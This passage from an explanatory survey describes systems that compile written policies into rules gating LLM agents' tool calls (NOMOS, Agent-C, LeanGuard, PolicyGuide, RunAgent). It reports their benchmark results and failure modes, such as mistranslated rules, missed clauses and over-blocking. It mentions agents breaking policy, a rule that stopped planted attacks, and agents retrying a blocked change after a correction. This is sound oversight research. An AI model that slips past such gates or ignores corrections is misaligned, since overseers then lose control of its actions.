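The sentence left other choices open too, and a rule has to settle each of them.

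| Open question | One possible answer | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which date gives a file's age? | The date of the last change | Copying the folder may reset the dates, so old logs look new |
| What counts as on hold? | The register lists the file by name | An entry for "all billing records" covers files it doesn't name |
| What counts as "can't tell"? | The lookup failed or found only a general entry | An out-of-date register gives a clear but wrong answer |
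| Whose approval counts? | Only the administrator's | The administrator is away, and the company's lawyer answers instead |
| How recent must the check be? | Within ten minutes before the deletion | The legal department adds a hold five minutes after the check |

A person or a model that reads the sentence also makes these choices, often without noticing. Writing the rule makes them visible, so the administrator can correct them. The rule prevents wrong deletions, but it can't make the agent delete the files that qualify.

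### Compiling a whole policy

A company's policy may contain dozens of guards, and translating them by hand is slow. Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, automates most of the translation. A program splits the policy into clauses, and a language model proposes rules for each clause five times, choosing conditions from a fixed list prepared by people. Another program compares each proposal with the descriptions of the agent's tools and repairs or rejects those that couldn't work. The system then keeps the rules that most of the attempts agree on.

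Many of the model's rules could not function. From the retail clause about authenticating the customer first, the model produced a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating. No conversation could have got past the first step. In a separate test without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. With the checks, 79 airline proposals became 10 rules, and 53 retail proposals became 5. Duplicates accounted for most of the reduction.

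A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong, so Yu and colleagues also replayed the rules over recordings of an agent that had worked without them, and counted how many calls each rule would have blocked in successful runs. The replay exposed an error in a rule derived from a phone-company policy. The policy said to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, but the rule banned requesting payment while a bill is overdue. It would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

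The airline's policy tells the agent to list the details and get an explicit "yes" before any actions that update the booking database. The compiled rule lets each "yes" cover only one change. The replay showed that this rule would have refused 5 of the 6 bookings made in successful runs, mostly because the agent had made several changes after one "yes". The system flags a rule for repair only at a 90% refusal rate, so this one stayed in force. The policy could mean that each action needs its own "yes" or that one "yes" covers the whole list, and the rule is a mistranslation only under the second reading. A language model that reviewed the refused calls accepted one "yes" for an announced list. In one case, a confirmed booking failed because of a formatting error, the gate blocked the retry, and the agent handed the customer over to a human.

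With the rules, an agent using the open-weight model Gemma 4 26B solved 47.6% of the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a customer-service test, up from 39.2%. That difference could be chance (the 95% interval runs from −1.2 to +18.0 points), but the share of tasks it would solve three times out of three rose more clearly, from 23.0% to 37.0%. Success on the retail tasks barely changed (52.4% and 50.2%). Judged by a separate set of handwritten rules, the share of changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. If one "yes" counts as approval for a whole list of changes, the starting figures are lower, at 36.8% and 13.6%, but the drop is still large.

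The airline gain probably comes from stopping wrong changes rather than helping the agent make right ones. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent must refuse, so an agent that never changed anything could score up to 48%. When Yu and colleagues put Llama 3.3 70B behind the same gate, its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. It made only 28 changes in 250 runs, so at least 89 of its 117 successes involved no change. In retail, where all but 7 of the 114 tasks require a change, the gate brought no gain.

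### Rules about order, and rules with proofs

Many guards concern order, such as "look up the hold before you delete the file". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which has a small language for writing such guards as rules. One rule says that before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up the customer by email, the lookup must have succeeded, and the order must belong to that customer. Without the last condition, the agent could look up one customer and open another's order. Similarly, the rule for the log files has to require a lookup of the same file. As the model writes a tool call, a solver (a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) tests whether the call fits the rules and the earlier calls. If it doesn't, the model has to write another.

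Kamath and colleagues encoded the airline and retail policies in this language. Compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The design guarantees 100% compliance with the rules as the researchers encoded them, because a call that breaks a rule never runs.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that allows or blocks an agent's calls using rules written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The researchers proved that the gate allows a call only when the formal policy does. The rules can require that an event happened earlier, or that a condition has held since that event. They can also set a time limit, which would settle how recent a register check must be. If a fact is missing, the gate blocks the call. A confirmation covers one exact action, works once, and lapses if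 the relevant records change.

Five small and mid-sized Qwen models carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids when they worked without the gate, and none with it. The message an agent gets after a blocked call also matters. Task success was 72.7% without the gate and fell to 68.9% when agents learned only that the call had not run. When the message included the broken rule and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation, success was 70.9%, which is not reliably different from the rate without the gate. Agents that got the hint also made fewer blocked calls (719, compared with 983 for those that didn't).

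The table compares task success under the three systems. The models and tests differ, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

| System and tasks | Model | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, airline | Gemma 4 26B | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| NOMOS, retail | Gemma 4 26B | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Agent-C, airline and retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Agent-C, airline and retail | GPT-5 | 66.1% | 70.6% |
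| LeanGuard with hints, three domains | Five Qwen models | 72.7% | 70.9% |

The Agent-C figures count a task as a success only if the agent also complied with the policy, which favors the gate. Even so, strict rules reduced task success only slightly in these tests, though they can reduce it far more elsewhere. Yu and colleagues also tried a rule that let an agent in a simulated Slack workspace write only to people and channels the user had named. It stopped every planted attack, but success on harmless tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because ordinary requests often involve a channel or link that the agent has to find.

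### Conditions a program can't observe

A gate can test a file's recorded age, but not whether deleting the file "makes sense". In one procedure examined in *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), staff must use their experience to decide whether a mismatched business name is a typo or an invention, and no rule over tool calls can replace that judgment.

Even consent is hard for a program to detect, because people give it in ordinary language. To decide whether a user had asked for a change, NOMOS looked for verbs from a list that included "update" and "pay", and it refused a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" wasn't on the list. LeanGuard's proofs start from a record that shows the customer confirmed. In the experiments, a separate language model produced that record and sometimes got it wrong.

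The effect of a call can be just as hard to determine. A general shell command can do almost anything, including delete a file, so LeanGuard blocks such commands when it can't determine what they would do. This is safe, but it would stop a coding agent that normally uses the command line to manage files.

### Duties that fall due after an action

In the phone-company tasks, the agent must confirm that a bill's status has changed to paid before telling the customer so. Kang and colleagues point out that checking calls before they run can't enforce this requirement, because it arises only after the payment has gone through. Agent-C's language can express the requirement, but if the agent stops without checking the status, the system can only end the run with an error.

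A rule can sometimes make such a duty a condition of the next action. If the administrator wants a record of every deletion, the gate can block each deletion until the agent has recorded the previous one. No deletion follows the last one, so the harness would have to check for its record before closing the session.

PolicyGuide turns the policy into a flowchart, and a second language model tracks the agent's progress through it and gives the agent the next required step. Kang and colleagues classified 54% of the phone company's requirements as depending on the outcome of an earlier step, compared with under 5% for the airline and the shop. The benefit was also largest for the phone company. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and guide, the share of tasks solved in all four attempts rose from 19.3% to 61.4% for the phone company, from 46.0% to 62.0% for the airline, and from 59.6% to 61.4% for the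 shop.

But the guide is a model, so it can be wrong about whether a step is complete. PolicyGuide also blocks only the first unauthorized change after each user message, so if the agent ignores the correction and tries again, the change goes through. Tasks also took about five and a half times as long.

### When the translation is wrong

A model may misread an instruction only some of the time, while a gate applies a wrong rule to every case it covers. If the rule for the logs uses the creation date but the administrator meant the date of the last change, the gate will let the agent delete every old log that is still in use.

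Yu and colleagues found a real example. The airline's policy says that customers can't modify basic economy flights but can change cabin. The compiled rule blocked both. The handwritten rules used for checking contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. They found it only when a language model reviewed the refused calls against the full policy.

Clauses that never become rules are harder to notice, because the gate doesn't refuse actions that break them. Of the 40 violations that remained in the retail tasks, 21 broke two clauses the compiler had missed. LeanGuard's proofs don't detect missing clauses, because they show that the gate follows the formal policy, not that the formal policy matches the written one.

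A wrong rule is easier to correct than a wrong reading inside a model, because people can inspect the rule and fix it once. To find such errors, Xu and colleagues have language models work through the same invented cases with the original procedure and with its translation, then look for differences. In one translation, they found a step that checked whether a referral existed but not whether it came from someone entitled to make one.

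### Plans in ordinary language

A lighter option is to leave the conditions in ordinary language and let a program control only the order of the steps. Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026), in *RunAgent*, do this with a few keywords. A plan for the log files might read:

1. List the logs older than 90 days.
2. FORALL logs on the list, look up the log in the register.
3. FORALL logs on the list, delete the log if the register shows no hold.
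4. IF the register was unclear about any log, ask the administrator about it.

The program makes sure the agent reaches every step and every file. Srivastava and colleagues added FORALL because models told to process a whole set often handle only part of it. A language model still judges whether each IF condition holds. This lets the plan include conditions that no formal rule could express, but the model can misjudge them.

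GPT-4o solved 58.3% of a set of calendar-scheduling problems directly, 46.9% when it had to follow a written plan by itself, and 81.1% when RunAgent ran the same kind of plan. GPT-4o is an old model, and scheduling a meeting is quite different from respecting a guard. Xu and colleagues provide more recent and more relevant evidence from 488 cases in 11 fields, including healthcare and customer service. Their system also splits a procedure into steps, gives each step only the information it needs, and leaves the branching to a program. Three models resolved 82% to 85% of the cases this way, but only 46% to 62% from the original text. The system is designed to prevent mistakes such as reading "high risk or recent acute care" as "high risk and recent acute care".

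If a step keeps failing its checks, RunAgent accepts an answer from a model without further checks and moves on. That may be reasonable for a calendar task, but a guard on an irreversible action, such as a deletion, should stop the work instead.

| Kind of guard | Example | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded fact must hold before a harmful action | Delete only if the register shows no hold | A formal rule in a gate |
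| One step must come before another | Get approval before deleting | A formal rule in a gate |
| The agent must cover every case or do something afterwards | Check all 400 files, then report | A plan under program control |
| The condition needs judgment | Delete the logs if nobody needs them | A model or a person decides, and a gate limits what can follow |

A harness can combine these approaches. A plan can take the agent through all 400 files, a model can judge whether "all billing records from the spring" covers a particular log, and a gate can block the deletion until the administrator has approved that judgment.
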